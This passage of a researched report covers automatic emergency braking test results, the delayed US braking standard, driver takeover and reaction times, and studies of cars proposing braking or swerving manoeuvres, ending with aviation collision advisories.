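| IIHS test since 2024 | 70 km/h | 23.6 m |
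| US standard for avoiding a vehicle ahead | 100 km/h | 48.2 m |

IIHS dropped its original test at the end of 2022 because every vehicle was getting the top rating. The new test runs at 50, 60 and 70 km/h, with car and motorcycle targets placed in the middle of the lane and to one side. According to IIHS's *Automakers make big strides in front crash prevention* (2025), only three of the first ten small SUVs earned a good or acceptable rating in April 2024. In the next batch, which included other types of vehicle, 22 of 30 did. IIHS (2026) reported in March that the share is above 77% among 2026 models.

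The cars had the most trouble avoiding motorcycles. All the cars rated acceptable hit the motorcycle target in the 70 km/h tests, some of them at more than 40 km/h. The cars rated poor hit it even in the 50 km/h tests when it was in the middle of the lane. Most of them still gave timely warnings for cars and lorries, so a car may detect a danger and still brake late or weakly.

The test also gives points for a warning at least 2.1 seconds before impact. At 50 km/h, a warning 2.1 seconds ahead gives the driver about 1.2 seconds to start braking hard in time to stop, but at 70 km/h only 0.9 seconds. IIHS also includes a semitrailer, but only to check the warning. The test driver steers out of the lane to avoid it, so the result doesn't show whether the car would have braked.

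The American motoring association AAA tested cars at higher speeds in *Out with the Old (Automatic Emergency Braking), In with the New*. Cars from 2024 avoided every collision at up to 56 km/h, while models from 2017 and 2018 avoided 51%. Three of the four new cars also stopped in time from 72 km/h, but none of those three did from 89 km/h. Four cars are a small sample, though the pattern fits the physics, because a car needs about two and a half times as much distance to brake from 89 km/h as from 56 km/h and has to recognise the danger from correspondingly further away.

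### Darkness and clothing

At night, recognition can fail even at low speeds. In tests reported in *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025), IIHS researchers drove three 2023 models at 40 km/h towards an adult dummy crossing a dark or dimly lit road. A Honda CR-V hit the dummy in 84% of runs, a Mazda CX-5 hit it in 88%, and a Subaru Forester hit it once.

The details point to the sensors and software as the cause. When the dummy wore white, the Honda did not slow at all without street lighting, lost 95% of its speed on average with some light on the crossing, and lost only 62% with twice as much light. Neither the Honda nor the Mazda slowed for a dummy with reflective strips on its arms and legs, the pattern that helps human drivers to recognise a moving person. The Honda had earned the second-highest rating in IIHS's ordinary night test, where the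 dummy wears a black shirt and blue trousers, so a good result with one set of clothes is weak evidence of how a car will respond to others.

AAA's *Nighttime Vehicle Pedestrian Detection Improves, But Risks Remain for Roadside Workers* (2025) found a similar mixture of progress and failure. Cars avoided 60% of collisions with pedestrians at night, up from none in 2019. In the daytime, high-visibility clothing did no harm, and cars avoided the pedestrian 95% of the time. At night, AAA found that the clothing's effect ranged from better avoidance to a complete loss of detection. This study, too, covered only four vehicles, according to 105.9 The Brew's *AAA Tests Automatic Braking Technology* (2025), a local radio report.

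The headlight beam also affects how well a car brakes on its own at night. In *The crash reduction potential of automatic emergency braking systems that respond to bicyclists*, Kidd, Riexinger and colleagues (2025) tested a 2023 Toyota RAV4 and a 2023 Subaru Forester approaching a slower bicycle from behind at 50 to 70 km/h. Both cars avoided or nearly avoided the bicycle by day and at night with high beams, but barely slowed at night with low beams. The same Subaru model had done very well with pedestrians in the dark, but at 40 km/h, when it didn't need to detect them from as far away.

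NHTSA has added pedestrian braking to the tests it publishes for car buyers. A 2026 Tesla Model Y built since November 2025 was the first model to pass all four of the agency's new driver-assistance tests, according to NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Announces Tesla Model Y Is the First Vehicle*. The announcement doesn't say how many other models were tested, so it is little evidence of how many would fail.

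### The US standard and its delay

The US standard, Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard No. 127, would require new cars to have such abilities before they can be sold. Following the infrastructure law of 2021, NHTSA proposed the standard in June 2023 and issued the final rule, *Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles*, in May 2024. Besides passing the track tests, a car must brake at higher speeds, where it may not be able to stop in time. *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* (Perez, 2026) puts the upper limits at 145 km/h for vehicles and 72 km/h for pedestrians.

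In November 2024, NHTSA accepted some requests to change the rule, and the U.S. Department of Transportation later delayed the date those changes would take effect. In April 2026, Harris, Cheatum and Brown wrote in *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* that lawsuits and a regulatory freeze under the Trump administration had left carmakers unsure when the standard would apply and in what form.

The two-year delay that NHTSA proposed on 24 November 2026 would give major carmakers until September 2031 and small manufacturers until September 2032. The agency's head, Jonathan Morrison, argued that the technology "has not progressed as much as expected". In preliminary tests, 2025 models had difficulty avoiding contact consistently at high speed and in low light, but the press release gives no figures. NHTSA is also asking for evidence on whether the requirements are practicable and on the risks of unexpected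 braking, so the content of the standard may change as well as the deadlines.

Safety groups objected the same day. Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, an alliance that includes insurers, calls the delay unnecessary in its *Statement on NHTSA Decision to Extend Compliance Deadline for AEB Rule* (2026). It points out that carmakers already had more than five years to prepare and that 90% of new cars have some form of AEB. It also finds it odd that the government is speeding up the approval of self-driving cars, which rely on automatic braking, while giving ordinary cars more time. The National Consumers League (2026) also opposed the delay.

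The 90% figure does little to show whether carmakers could meet the original deadline, because it includes cars that only meet the old pledge. The failures in AAA's tests at 89 km/h suggest that many cars still needed major improvement in 2024. The rapid rise in IIHS ratings is hard to reconcile with Morrison's complaint about slow progress, but those tests stop at 70 km/h, and a car at 100 km/h needs twice the braking distance. Judging whether the deadline was feasible would require NHTSA's results for 2025 models at the higher speeds, and data on how much the newest models have improved on them.

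## How quickly drivers respond

The driver's response time determines which crashes intermediate automation can prevent. The earlier examples used a response time of one second, which drivers can match when they are waiting for a signal. Surprised drivers usually take longer, and the slowest take much longer than the average.

### The steps of a response

After a warning, a driver has to look up, understand the scene, choose between braking and steering, move a hand or foot, and then brake or steer hard enough to avoid the crash. Response time ends at the first braking or steering input, so it doesn't include the time the driver then takes to brake or steer hard enough.

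Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, pooled 129 studies of drivers resuming control from a car that had been driving itself. They also cite one of their own experiments, in which drivers took longer to move their arms back to the controls than to notice and understand the signal. This helps to explain why holding a phone slows drivers much more than talking on one does.

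The time needed to choose a manoeuvre depends on the traffic. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) lists an experiment in which young drivers took over in front of an obstacle. They needed 2.58 seconds on average in light traffic and 3.52 seconds in dense traffic, where they also had to find a gap. A phone conversation changed the averages by less than 0.4 seconds.

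### Surprised drivers in manual driving

The fastest responses come from people who know roughly what to expect. In the simulator experiments in *The effects of driving with different levels of unreliable automation* (de Winter, Stanton and colleagues, 2016), drivers had to step in about every three minutes. According to Zhang and colleagues, these drivers took 0.87 seconds on average to brake for a red stop sign, with a standard deviation of only 0.24 seconds.

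Real emergencies are rare, so a driver's first, unprepared response is a better guide. *How Do Drivers Respond to Silent Automation Failures?* (Bianchi Piccinini, Lehtonen and colleagues, 2019) collects five simulator studies in which a vehicle ahead braked unexpectedly while participants drove manually with no other task.

| Gap to the vehicle ahead | How hard it braked | Drivers | Average time to brake |
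|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 s | 5.9 m/s² | 10 in cars | 1.04 s |
| 1.5 s | 5.0 m/s² | 20 in cars | 2.18 s |
| 1.5 s | 3.4 m/s² | 48 in trucks | 1.82 s |
| 2.5 s | 5.4 m/s² | 8 in cars | 3.16 s |
| 5.0 s | 9.0 m/s² | 46 in trucks | 3.32 s |

The averages differ by a factor of three, although all these drivers were free to watch the road. The quickest group was already closing on the vehicle ahead at 32 km/h when it braked. The two slowest groups had the largest gaps, so the danger took longer to become obvious and they had less need to hurry.

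Any time a distracted driver spends looking away adds to these figures. A driver who reads a message for two seconds at 50 km/h covers 28 metres before the response can begin. In a virtual driving task, people also braked more slowly when their expectations about distractions turned out to be wrong (Massironi, Petilli and colleagues, 2025, *Prepared for the expected but unready for the unexpected*).

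### Drivers returning from automated driving

Takeover time is the time from a takeover request, or from the danger itself if the car gives no request, to the driver's first intervention. The 129 studies reported 520 average takeover times for different groups and conditions, with a mean of 2.72 seconds. These averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, and the highest came from a study that gave drivers a 60-second countdown.

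Zhang and colleagues also compared conditions within the same study, which separates the effect of one change from other differences between experiments:

| Change | Effect on average takeover time |
|---|---|
| More time available | 1.35 s slower |
| Holding a phone or other device | 1.33 s slower |
| Eyes closed beforehand | 1.19 s slower |
| Other traffic nearby | 0.49 s slower |
| Watching or reading something hands-free | 0.29 s slower |
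| Takeover request instead of none | 0.58 s faster |
| Second takeover instead of the first | 1.00 s faster |
| Sound or vibration instead of a visual signal alone | 1.41 s faster |

The figures for closed eyes, traffic and the type of signal each come from five or fewer studies. Age had no consistent effect, perhaps because older drivers make up for slower reactions by taking over sooner than they need to.

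Drivers take over faster when they have less time, so 2.72 seconds is not a human limit. An earlier review that Zhang and colleagues summarise found average takeover times of 1.14 seconds when drivers had 3 seconds, 2.05 when they had 4, and 3.04 when they had 7. Drivers with time to spare check their mirrors or adjust their position before taking the controls. In the most urgent situations, where drivers had at most 8 seconds before a collision or were told to react at once, the mean takeover time was 2.25 seconds.

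Practice shortens response times, so many published averages are too low for a real emergency. In 92 of the 129 studies, the same people went through several conditions. A driver on the road may meet a first emergency after years of uneventful driving, with no recent practice.

Liang and colleagues reviewed 100 articles published up to 2025 and conclude that no fixed amount of time suits every driver. They propose that the car predict how long the particular driver will need in each situation and add a buffer. If the car instead gives everyone more time, drivers may take a very early request for a false alarm and ignore it.

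Some cars give drivers far less time than any of these studies did. In the road tests reported in *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios*, two cars that were failing to stay in their lane issued a takeover request about half a second before they left it. Almost no driver who waits for such a request can respond in time.

### The slow tail

The average takeover time doesn't show how long the slowest drivers take, and they are the most likely to crash. Takeover times are skewed, with many moderately quick responses and a long tail of slow ones. The slow responses raise the average above the median, by about 12% in the 14 studies that reported both.

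In the light-traffic experiment above, drivers took an average of 2.58 seconds to respond, with a standard deviation of 0.97 seconds. If the times follow a log-normal curve, a common shape for skewed data, half the drivers respond within 2.4 seconds, but one in twenty needs more than 4.4 seconds and one in a hundred more than 5.6. Under this assumption, more than a quarter of drivers would respond too late if the car allowed 3 seconds, even though that is longer than the average response time.

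Conditions that slow the average driver's response also tend to make response times vary more between drivers. Across the studies that Zhang and colleagues pooled, the correlation between the mean response time and its standard deviation was 0.82. Holding a phone therefore probably delays the slowest drivers by more than the 1.33 seconds it adds to the average.

The true tail of takeover times is longer than the recorded one, because people who never respond have no takeover time and are left out of the average. De Winter and colleagues found that drivers reacted quickly to a stop sign, a pedestrian or a braking car, but often failed to react when the automation switched off at low speed. Zhang and colleagues warn against using their results to estimate crash risk or set a safe time allowance, because a crash may result from an extreme case, such as a sleeping driver.

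### Taking control and avoiding the crash

A driver can grab the wheel quickly without doing anything useful with it. In *Coming Back into the Loop*, Louw, Markkula and colleagues (2017) therefore separately measured when drivers switched off the automation and when they began a deliberate manoeuvre to avoid a crash.

In a simulator study, 75 drivers sat in a car that drove itself along a motorway at 113 km/h. For 100 seconds before each event, the simulator limited what some of them could see. One group had a clear view, another saw the road through light fog, and a third saw only an opaque grey screen. A fourth group had a clear view but repeated numbers aloud, and a fifth answered quiz questions in front of the grey screen. Then the fog and grey screen disappeared, and a flashing symbol told the drivers to check the road. Three seconds later, in the critical events, the vehicle ahead braked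 at 5 m/s².

The drivers with a clear view took control 3.70 seconds after the symbol appeared, while those who had been looking at a grey screen took 4.53 seconds. But all five groups began to avoid the crash at about the same time, between 4.68 and 5.10 seconds after the symbol appeared, and the differences were not statistically significant. The clear-view group held the controls for 1.25 seconds on average before starting to avoid the crash, and the grey-screen group for 0.57 seconds.

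The start of avoidance followed how fast the danger grew. A vehicle of width *w* at distance *d* takes up an angle of about *w* ÷ *d* in the driver's view. If the gap closes at speed *v*, that angle grows at a rate of *w* × *v* ÷ *d*². Dividing the growth by the angle itself gives

relative growth of the image = *v* ÷ *d* = 1 ÷ time to collision.

As a driver gets closer to a vehicle ahead, the vehicle's image grows, which researchers call looming. The driver can judge this growth by eye without knowing the vehicle's width, distance or speed. When a car 30 metres ahead is getting closer at 3 metres per second, its image grows by 10% per second, which is easy to miss. At 9 metres per second, the image grows by 30% per second, and the time to collision is 3.3 seconds.

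Most of Louw and colleagues' drivers began to act before looming reached that 30%. All 16 drivers who crashed began later and only braked. Some others who began equally late avoided a crash by steering. This fits the earlier calculation that, at high speed, swerving can still work after it is too late to stop.

The experiment doesn't show that looking away is harmless. The fog lifted three seconds before the vehicle ahead braked, and within two seconds the groups were looking at the road in similar ways, so everyone could see the danger develop. A driver who is still reading when the vehicle ahead brakes doesn't see it looming. With only 15 people in each group, the experiment could also have missed a modest delay.

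Bianchi Piccinini and colleagues turned the idea into a model in which looming adds up over time until the driver brakes. In its simplest form, the total grows at 2.7 times the looming, and the driver brakes when it reaches 1. If looming stays at 30% per second, the driver brakes after 1 ÷ (2.7 × 0.3) = 1.2 seconds, or after 0.6 seconds if it stays at 60%. This rule accounts for 77% of the variation among the five averages for surprised drivers, although the researchers chose 2.7 to fit those same averages.

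A single reaction time therefore cannot describe a driver. A figure such as 2.72 seconds means little unless we know which events started and ended the timing, how fast the danger was growing and whether the driver expected it. Adding a typical takeover time to a car's processing time also does not reliably give the moment when effective braking starts, since the driver may have touched the pedal without pressing it hard, or may have been waiting because the danger still looked small. Louw and colleagues conclude that designers should focus more on getting drivers to start avoiding the danger early than on how quickly they take the controls.

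### Looking at an obstacle and hitting it

*Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018) reports that a driver can watch an obstacle right up to the moment of hitting it. On a Swedish test track, drivers spent 30 minutes supervising a car that steered and controlled its speed almost perfectly. The vehicle ahead then pulled out of the lane and revealed a stationary object, an inflatable car or a rubbish bag. Of the 76 drivers in the two experiments with this set-up, 21 crashed while looking at the object.

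*Driver conflict response during supervised automation* (Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues, 2021) describes the same event in more detail. A safety driver hidden in the back seat simulated the automation. The test car was following another vehicle at up to 70 km/h when the object first came into view about 11 seconds ahead. The vehicle in front then hid the object until about 3 seconds before impact. The test car neither braked nor gave a warning.

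The drivers had been instructed to supervise the car continuously and warned that it might not handle objects in the lane. Reminders kept their eyes on the road, and 30 drivers also had to keep their hands on the wheel. Neither the reminders nor the hands-on rule prevented the crashes. Drivers showed surprise sooner when the object was a car than when it was a bag, but they didn't steer any sooner.

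According to Pipkorn and colleagues, 95% of the drivers who crashed said afterwards that they had expected the car to act, and 77% said that they had realised too late, or not at all, that they needed to act themselves. Only drivers who reported high trust crashed. They were later than the others at every step, from the first sign of surprise to steering and braking, and some never put their hands on the wheel.

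The looming model may explain why drivers respond more slowly when they rely on adaptive cruise control. They expect the car ahead to loom briefly, then stop looming as the system brakes. In the model, only looming beyond what they expect counts as evidence that they need to step in, so that evidence builds more slowly. In Bianchi Piccinini and colleagues' simulator, drivers braked later when adaptive cruise control failed without warning than when they were using ordinary cruise control, which never brakes for traffic. But the idea that drivers become less alert when they only supervise fitted the data about equally well.

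The role of expectation is uncertain because the drivers rated their trust after the event, and someone who has just hit a rubbish bag has a motive to say that the car should have stopped. Pipkorn and colleagues also report that 70% of those who crashed had looked at the road ahead relatively little during the previous half hour. This inattention may have been a sign of too much trust or a cause of the late response, although where drivers were looking at the moment of danger doesn't explain these crashes.

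Victor and colleagues' results also lack a comparison with ordinary driving. Wiggerich's *Development of a Performance-Based Procedure for SAE Level 2 Driver Engagement Assessments* provides one, from a study at Germany's Federal Highway Research Institute. Thirty-nine people followed another vehicle around a test track in a Tesla Model 3 for about half an hour, 20 supervising Autopilot, a Level 2 system, and 19 driving manually. The vehicle ahead then swerved around a stationary target, as in the Swedish tests.

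| | Manual driving | Autopilot |
|---|---|---|
| Drivers who hit the target | 0 of 19 | 3 of 20 |
| Average of the shortest time to collision | 3.79 s | 1.26 s |
| Drivers who came within 1 s of impact | None | About half |

The difference in crashes could be chance (*p* = 0.079), but the difference in margin is too large to be chance. Some of the difference in margin may come from following distance, because Autopilot was on its closest setting while the manual drivers chose their own gap. The test also undercounts the drivers who failed to respond, because the Tesla had FCW and AEB, which could slow it before impact.

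Misplaced trust probably doesn't fully explain why drivers respond later when supervising. In *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, Lee, Gonçalves and colleagues (2026) told 48 drivers that their simulated car could not respond to any hazard. The drivers met a hazard about once a minute, so they had good reason to stay ready. In the events that became dangerous, they looked at the hazard about equally early whether they were driving manually or supervising with their hands off the wheel, but they acted 0.6 to 1.1 seconds later when supervising.

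When a pedestrian approached from the left, for example, manual drivers braked or steered 0.58 seconds before the crossing became dangerous, while drivers supervising the automation did so 0.39 seconds after. Manual drivers were also more likely to react to pedestrians who then stopped at the kerb. A manual driver can ease off the accelerator as a precaution, but a supervising driver has to interrupt the automation to do the same, which may seem worthwhile only once the danger is certain.

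### From simulators to roads

Most of these response times come from simulators, including those from all five studies of surprised manual drivers. Only five of the 129 takeover studies used a real car. Zhang and colleagues expect the direction of an effect to carry over to the road more reliably than its exact size. For example, holding a phone should also slow drivers on the road, but perhaps not by 1.33 seconds.

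A simulated crash hurts nobody, so drivers may feel less urgency and take more risks. A simulator may also poorly reproduce the movement and distance cues that drivers use to judge whether an object is stationary and how hard they are braking. Researchers can also use simulators to stage emergencies that would be unethical on a road, so a large share of the published cases are extreme.

Liang and colleagues compare the 2.72-second average with 1,143 takeovers in real cars from four manufacturers, for which they calculated an overall average of 1.14 seconds. The manufacturers' individual averages ranged from 0.83 to 3.10 seconds. The difference between 2.72 and 1.14 seconds is weak evidence about simulators, because the people in the real cars were mainly trained test drivers watching prototypes that they expected to fail, unlike an ordinary owner who has been watching a film.

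In *The driver response process in assisted and automated driving*, Pipkorn (2022) tested ordinary drivers in real cars, again with a hidden driver in place of the automation. When the car issued a takeover request before the obstacle appeared, nobody crashed in the kind of event in which many supervising drivers had crashed. Pipkorn could not confirm the severe delays that simulator studies had found after automated driving. On public roads, however, drivers looked at the road ahead less than in manual driving for up to 15 seconds after the request.

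The crashes that Victor and colleagues recorded also happened in a real car, so the real-car results do not all suggest that drivers are safer. The results differed because of what the car told the driver. A clear, early request made the driver's responsibility obvious, while a supervised system that had worked perfectly for half an hour gave no sign that it was about to fail. An emergency proposal to brake or swerve would be as clear as a takeover request but would usually come much later, so neither result can be applied directly to intermediate automation.

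### The UN's "competent and careful" driver

Regulators need a standard driver to judge which crashes an automated car should avoid. UN Regulation 157 covers Level 3 systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways and similar roads. It requires such a system to perform at least as well as a "competent and careful human driver" would, and it gives models of that driver. One of them has fixed values:

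| Step | Value |
|---|---|
| Another vehicle starts to cut in | It strays more than 0.375 m from its usual line |
| The vehicle ahead brakes sharply | It slows at more than 5 m/s² |
| Judging the risk | 0.4 s |
| Delay before braking starts | 0.75 s |
| Building up to full braking | 0.6 s |
| Full braking | 0.774 *g*, or 7.6 m/s² |

When a vehicle cuts in, the situation counts as dangerous in the model if the time to collision is below 2 seconds. The imaginary driver then brakes and never swerves. If this driver would have avoided the collision, the collision is considered preventable, and the automated car has to avoid it too.

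The first two delays add up to 1.15 seconds, close to the fastest of the five averages for surprised drivers. The gradual build-up of braking adds about as much stopping distance as another 0.3 seconds of delay. The model driver needs about 33 metres to stop from 50 km/h. The model does not cover pedestrians, but a driver with these delays would hit the child behind the parked cars at about 45 km/h.

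The model may still be slower than careful drivers in some situations. It either does nothing or brakes fully, whereas a good driver may notice a car edging towards the lane and slow down a little early. In simulations based on 38 real near-crashes with vehicles cutting in, one of the regulation's two models generally braked later than the human drivers had. The other model uses fuzzy logic, which lets the imaginary driver brake gently while the risk is moderate.

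For automated driving more broadly, UNECE's *ADS guidance and interpretation document* treats the competent and careful driver as a general concept, not tied to any one technology. Manufacturers have to explain how they define and apply it, allowing for differences between countries. They may combine several methods, none of which is presumed better than the others.

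## What happens when the car proposes a manoeuvre

When the car proposes a manoeuvre, the driver only has to understand it and carry it out, whereas a plain warning leaves the driver to work out what is wrong and what to do about it. A proposal could save the time that drivers spend comparing braking with swerving or looking for a gap in the next lane, but they would still need time to look up from a phone or move a foot to the brake.

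### Why leave the last step to the driver

The argument for intermediate automation is that cars and drivers are good at different things. A car's sensors can cover every direction at once and measure the speed of a vehicle coming up from behind, which a driver has to estimate from a glance in the mirror. The driver may recognise that an object on the road is only a paper bag, or that a police officer is waving traffic to the left, when the software does not. The driver can also ignore a bad proposal, whereas a false activation makes the car brake or swerve before anyone can object.

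Proposing a manoeuvre also has a legal advantage. UN rules ban automatic emergency swerves from crossing lane markings, but the ban does not apply to drivers, so a car could propose a full lane change that it is not allowed to make by itself.

A little algebra shows when the driver's check improves the outcome. Let *m* be the probability that the car picks the wrong manoeuvre. Let *c* be the share of wrong proposals that the driver catches and corrects, and *r* the share of right proposals that the driver fails to follow. Then

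probability of the right manoeuvre under full automation = 1 − *m*

probability under intermediate automation = (1 − *m*) × (1 − *r*) + *m* × *c*.

Intermediate automation does better when *m* is greater than *r* ÷ (*r* + *c*). If a driver catches half of the wrong proposals and fails to follow 2% of the right ones, the check helps only when the car is wrong more than 3.8% of the time. As cars get better at choosing, drivers have to become more reliable at following good advice, or they will add more mistakes than they catch. The formula also overstates the benefit of intermediate automation, because it ignores the delay the driver adds.

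### Testing an arrow against a bare vibration

Stanton, Eriksson and colleagues tested such proposals in a driving simulator for *Rolling out the red (and green) carpet* (2019). The 25 participants, aged 19 to 36, played a game on a tablet while the car drove itself at 110 km/h in the right-hand lane of a motorway. The car then came up behind a vehicle doing 58 km/h. When the time to collision reached 12 seconds, the seat vibrated as a takeover request.

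A group of faster cars was approaching in the left lane at 150 km/h. In half of the events they were about 165 metres behind, which left enough room to change lanes ahead of them. In the other half they were only 50 metres behind, so the driver had to brake and let them pass. Each participant drove with four versions of the request:

- The seat vibrated, with no picture.
- A blue sphere also marked the slow vehicle ahead.
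- A "carpet" also showed whether the left lane was free, as a green strip along the lane or a red barrier beside it.
- An arrow also proposed the manoeuvre. It was green and pointed left for a lane change, or red and pointed backwards for braking.

Augmented reality made the pictures look like part of the road. Only the arrow fully counts as intermediate automation, because the carpet leaves the choice of manoeuvre to the driver.

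| Display | Right choice when braking was needed | Right choice when the lane was free | Braked although the lane was free | Median time to change into the free lane |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vibration only | 77.3% | 96.0% | 12.0% | 6.97 s |
| Sphere | 78.7% | 86.7% | 33.3% | 6.65 s |
| Carpet | 85.3% | 100% | 2.7% | 5.54 s |
| Arrow | 84.0% | 100% | 6.7% | 5.54 s |

With every display, the median driver looked at the road after about 1.5 seconds and had a hand on the wheel after about 2, so the arrow did not bring drivers back to the controls sooner. It saved time later, when they had to decide what to do. Drivers changed lanes 1.4 seconds sooner with the arrow than with the vibration alone, a statistically significant difference. When they had to brake, the median time to touch the pedal was 3.04 seconds with the arrow and 3.56 with the vibration alone.

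The improvement in choices is less certain. Each percentage for braking is based on 75 events, so the rise from 77.3% to 84.0% amounts to five more correct decisions. The events also mostly alternated between braking and changing lanes, so an observant participant could have guessed the next one.

Drivers did about as well with the carpet as with the arrow, although they braked more quickly and harder with the arrow. Much of the benefit may therefore come from showing drivers whether the next lane is free, rather than from proposing a manoeuvre. When the lane was free, drivers did worse with only the danger marked than with no marking, perhaps because they took the sphere as a sign to brake.

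The advice was always right, but drivers pulled out in front of the faster cars in 12 of the 75 events in which the red arrow proposed braking. Across both kinds of event, they failed to follow the arrow 8% of the time. If *r* is 0.08 in the formula above, even a driver who catches every wrong proposal improves the outcome only when the car is wrong more than 7.4% of the time. That is a high error rate for a safety system, though other drivers and situations would give a different threshold.

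Drivers also seemed to check the traffic less when they had an arrow. In the braking events, about 70 metres after the request, their heads pointed closer to straight ahead than with the vibration alone. Stanton and colleagues suggest that the arrow either reduced the need to check the left lane or held the drivers' gaze. If drivers look at the arrow instead of the traffic, they are less able to notice when the arrow is wrong.

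Twelve seconds is far longer than most emergencies allow. The cars were 173 metres apart when the request came, and a driver who took three seconds to respond could still avoid the slow vehicle by braking at 0.8 m/s², a tenth of the deceleration in hard braking. The experiment shows that a proposal can help people choose when they have time to think. It provides little evidence about cases like the child behind the parked cars, who would reach the car's path before the median driver in this experiment had a hand on the wheel.

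### Following a simple instruction with less time

Drivers can follow an instruction about which way to swerve with about half as much time. In Louw, Merat and Jamson's *Engaging with Highly Automated Driving*, 16 young drivers in a desktop simulator were travelling at 108 km/h when the vehicle ahead changed lanes and revealed a stationary vehicle 6.5 seconds from impact. In some runs, the stationary vehicle's colour indicated whether to pass it on the left or the right.

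When drivers could choose freely, they went the same way as the vehicle ahead in 96% of cases. But they obeyed the colour in 98% of the runs where it required the opposite direction, and nobody crashed. After a minute of automated driving, they started steering later than in manual driving and then swerved more violently. These are good results for intermediate automation, but each driver did 13 similar runs and knew roughly what to expect.

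The instruction also has to keep the same meaning. *Interaction of oculomotor and manual behavior* reports an experiment in which people in a driving simulator had to steer either towards or away from a signal. Their first movement was in the wrong direction in at most 5% of trials when the task stayed the same, but in about 45% when the two tasks were mixed. Drivers corrected most of these errors, after an average of 0.23 seconds.

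In an emergency, that is about a quarter of the 0.89 seconds needed for the two-metre swerve in the earlier example, and by then the car has started moving the wrong way. A car that sometimes marks the danger and sometimes the way out would make this mistake more likely.

Drivers may also understand a proposal but disagree with it. *Designing Safe Transition Phases with Minimal Risk Maneuvers of Automated Vehicles* (Karakaya, 2024) describes four studies of cars that bring themselves to a safe stop when they reach their limits. Drivers intervened mainly because they preferred a different manoeuvre from the one the car was performing, which was often the case. Giving them information about traffic in the neighbouring lanes could reduce the risk of a collision under some conditions. This fits the good results for the carpet, because a driver who can see why the car proposes braking has less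 reason to overrule it.

### Sound, vibration, speech and pictures

The signal has to get the driver's attention and convey a manoeuvre, and few signals do both well. In the pooled takeover studies described earlier, drivers took over faster after sound or vibration than after a visual signal alone. A driver who is reading can feel a vibrating seat without looking up. But vibration conveys complicated information poorly, so Stanton and colleagues recommend sound or vibration for the alert and pictures or speech for the content.

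Newer results from Honda complicate the ranking. In *Novel Interfaces That Enhance a Driver's Ability to Perceive Forward Collision Risks*, Matsuoka, Nojiri and colleagues tested signals that warn but propose no manoeuvre, using 17 drivers in a simulator. The drivers followed 30 metres behind a vehicle at 72 km/h while searching for circles on a touchscreen. The vehicle ahead then braked at about 4 m/s². In every run, an amber light flashed when the time to collision fell below 1.8 seconds. In most runs, drivers also got one of four signals that started earlier and grew stronger as the danger increased.

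| Added signal | Drivers looked up sooner by | Drivers braked sooner by |
|---|---|---|
| Red panel on the instrument display | 1.65 s | 1.33 s |
| Tightening seatbelt | 1.71 s | 1.23 s |
| Vibrating seat | 1.71 s | 1.18 s |
| Recorded road and engine noise | 0.86 s | 0.67 s |

Much of this improvement must come from the earlier start. At these speeds, the amber light came on about 2.5 seconds after the vehicle ahead had begun to brake. The four added signals all started at the same level of risk, so comparing them with each other is fairer. The red panel worked as well as the belt and the seat, which suggests that a large, bright visual signal can reach a driver who is looking elsewhere. The sound that performed poorly built up gradually, so the result may not hold for a sharp beep. But in a second, less dangerous scenario, Matsuoka and colleagues found no early signal that was both effective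 and acceptable to drivers.

A car can use speech to tell a driver who isn't looking at any display which manoeuvre to make, but hearing the instruction takes time. If a driver needs half a second to hear the word "brake", a car at 100 km/h covers 14 metres in that time. Stanton and colleagues suggest adding speech to make drivers more likely to comply, but they did not test it.

Augmented reality can put a green arrow on the lane the driver should enter, so the driver does not have to match a dashboard symbol to a place on the road. This is convenient, but it is dangerous when the arrow points to the wrong lane.

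### When the advice is missing or wrong

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on what an automated system indicates and to discount other evidence. It leads to errors of omission, in which the driver fails to act because the system gave no advice, and errors of commission, in which the driver follows wrong advice.

Inagaki describes an experiment on omission in which twenty students drove with adaptive cruise control that could brake only gently. The vehicle ahead sometimes braked much harder. In the first three trials, the students had to notice this themselves. In the next seven, an alert came on immediately each time. In the eleventh, the alert failed to appear, and the students responded significantly late. A few correct alerts had been enough to make them wait for the next one. Drivers who get used to proposals may also wait for them, and intermediate automation would then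 make the dangers that the car misses more serious.

The driving experiments above never gave anyone wrong advice about a manoeuvre, so the evidence on errors of commission comes from other tasks. It varies enormously:

- *Fast, Accurate, but Sometimes Too-Compelling Support* (2023) tested people who searched for objects with the help of an augmented-reality headset. When a cue marked the wrong location, they made an error about 92% of the time, mainly by following the cue. With an icon instead of a marked location, the error rate was 60%, and only about half of those errors came from following the cue.
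- In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), 1,592 members of the American public made decisions with advice from an AI system. They followed wrong advice in only 9% of trials and rejected correct advice more often than that. Cadets at the US Military Academy were less likely to follow wrong advice, but they too rejected correct advice more often than they accepted wrong advice.

A green arrow on the road works more like the marked location, because it replaces the search that would have revealed the mistake. A driver directed into an occupied lane can find out only by looking there. Time pressure might make drivers more likely to follow a wrong arrow, but *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a paper on AI advice in pathology, notes that earlier research disagrees about whether it increases automation bias. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that the size of the bias seems to vary with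 the task, the interface and who is accountable. Measuring it in drivers would require experiments in which the arrow is sometimes wrong.

Wrong advice can also do harm later by reducing the driver's trust in the car. Kaufman (2025), in *Improving Human-Autonomous Vehicle Interaction in Complex Systems*, showed 232 people simulated drives in which the car explained its decisions. Wrong explanations lowered participants' trust in the car and their willingness to rely on it. Participants also rated its driving as worse, although the driving was identical. A driver who has received one absurd proposal may well hesitate over the next, even if it is right.

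### Collision advisories in airliners

Airliners have used intermediate automation for decades. The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) exchanges radio signals with nearby aircraft and works out whether any is on a collision course. It first alerts the pilots with the words "traffic, traffic". If the danger grows, it issues a resolution advisory, such as "climb, climb" or "descend, descend". When both aircraft have TCAS, the systems coordinate so that one crew gets an advisory to climb and the other to descend.

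Inagaki gives pilots' expected response time as 5 seconds, which is between a seventh and a third of the 15 to 35 seconds that an advisory allows them. A driver who takes one second to respond to a danger 1.6 seconds away uses more than 60% of the available time, before counting the car's own processing time.

### The collision of 2002

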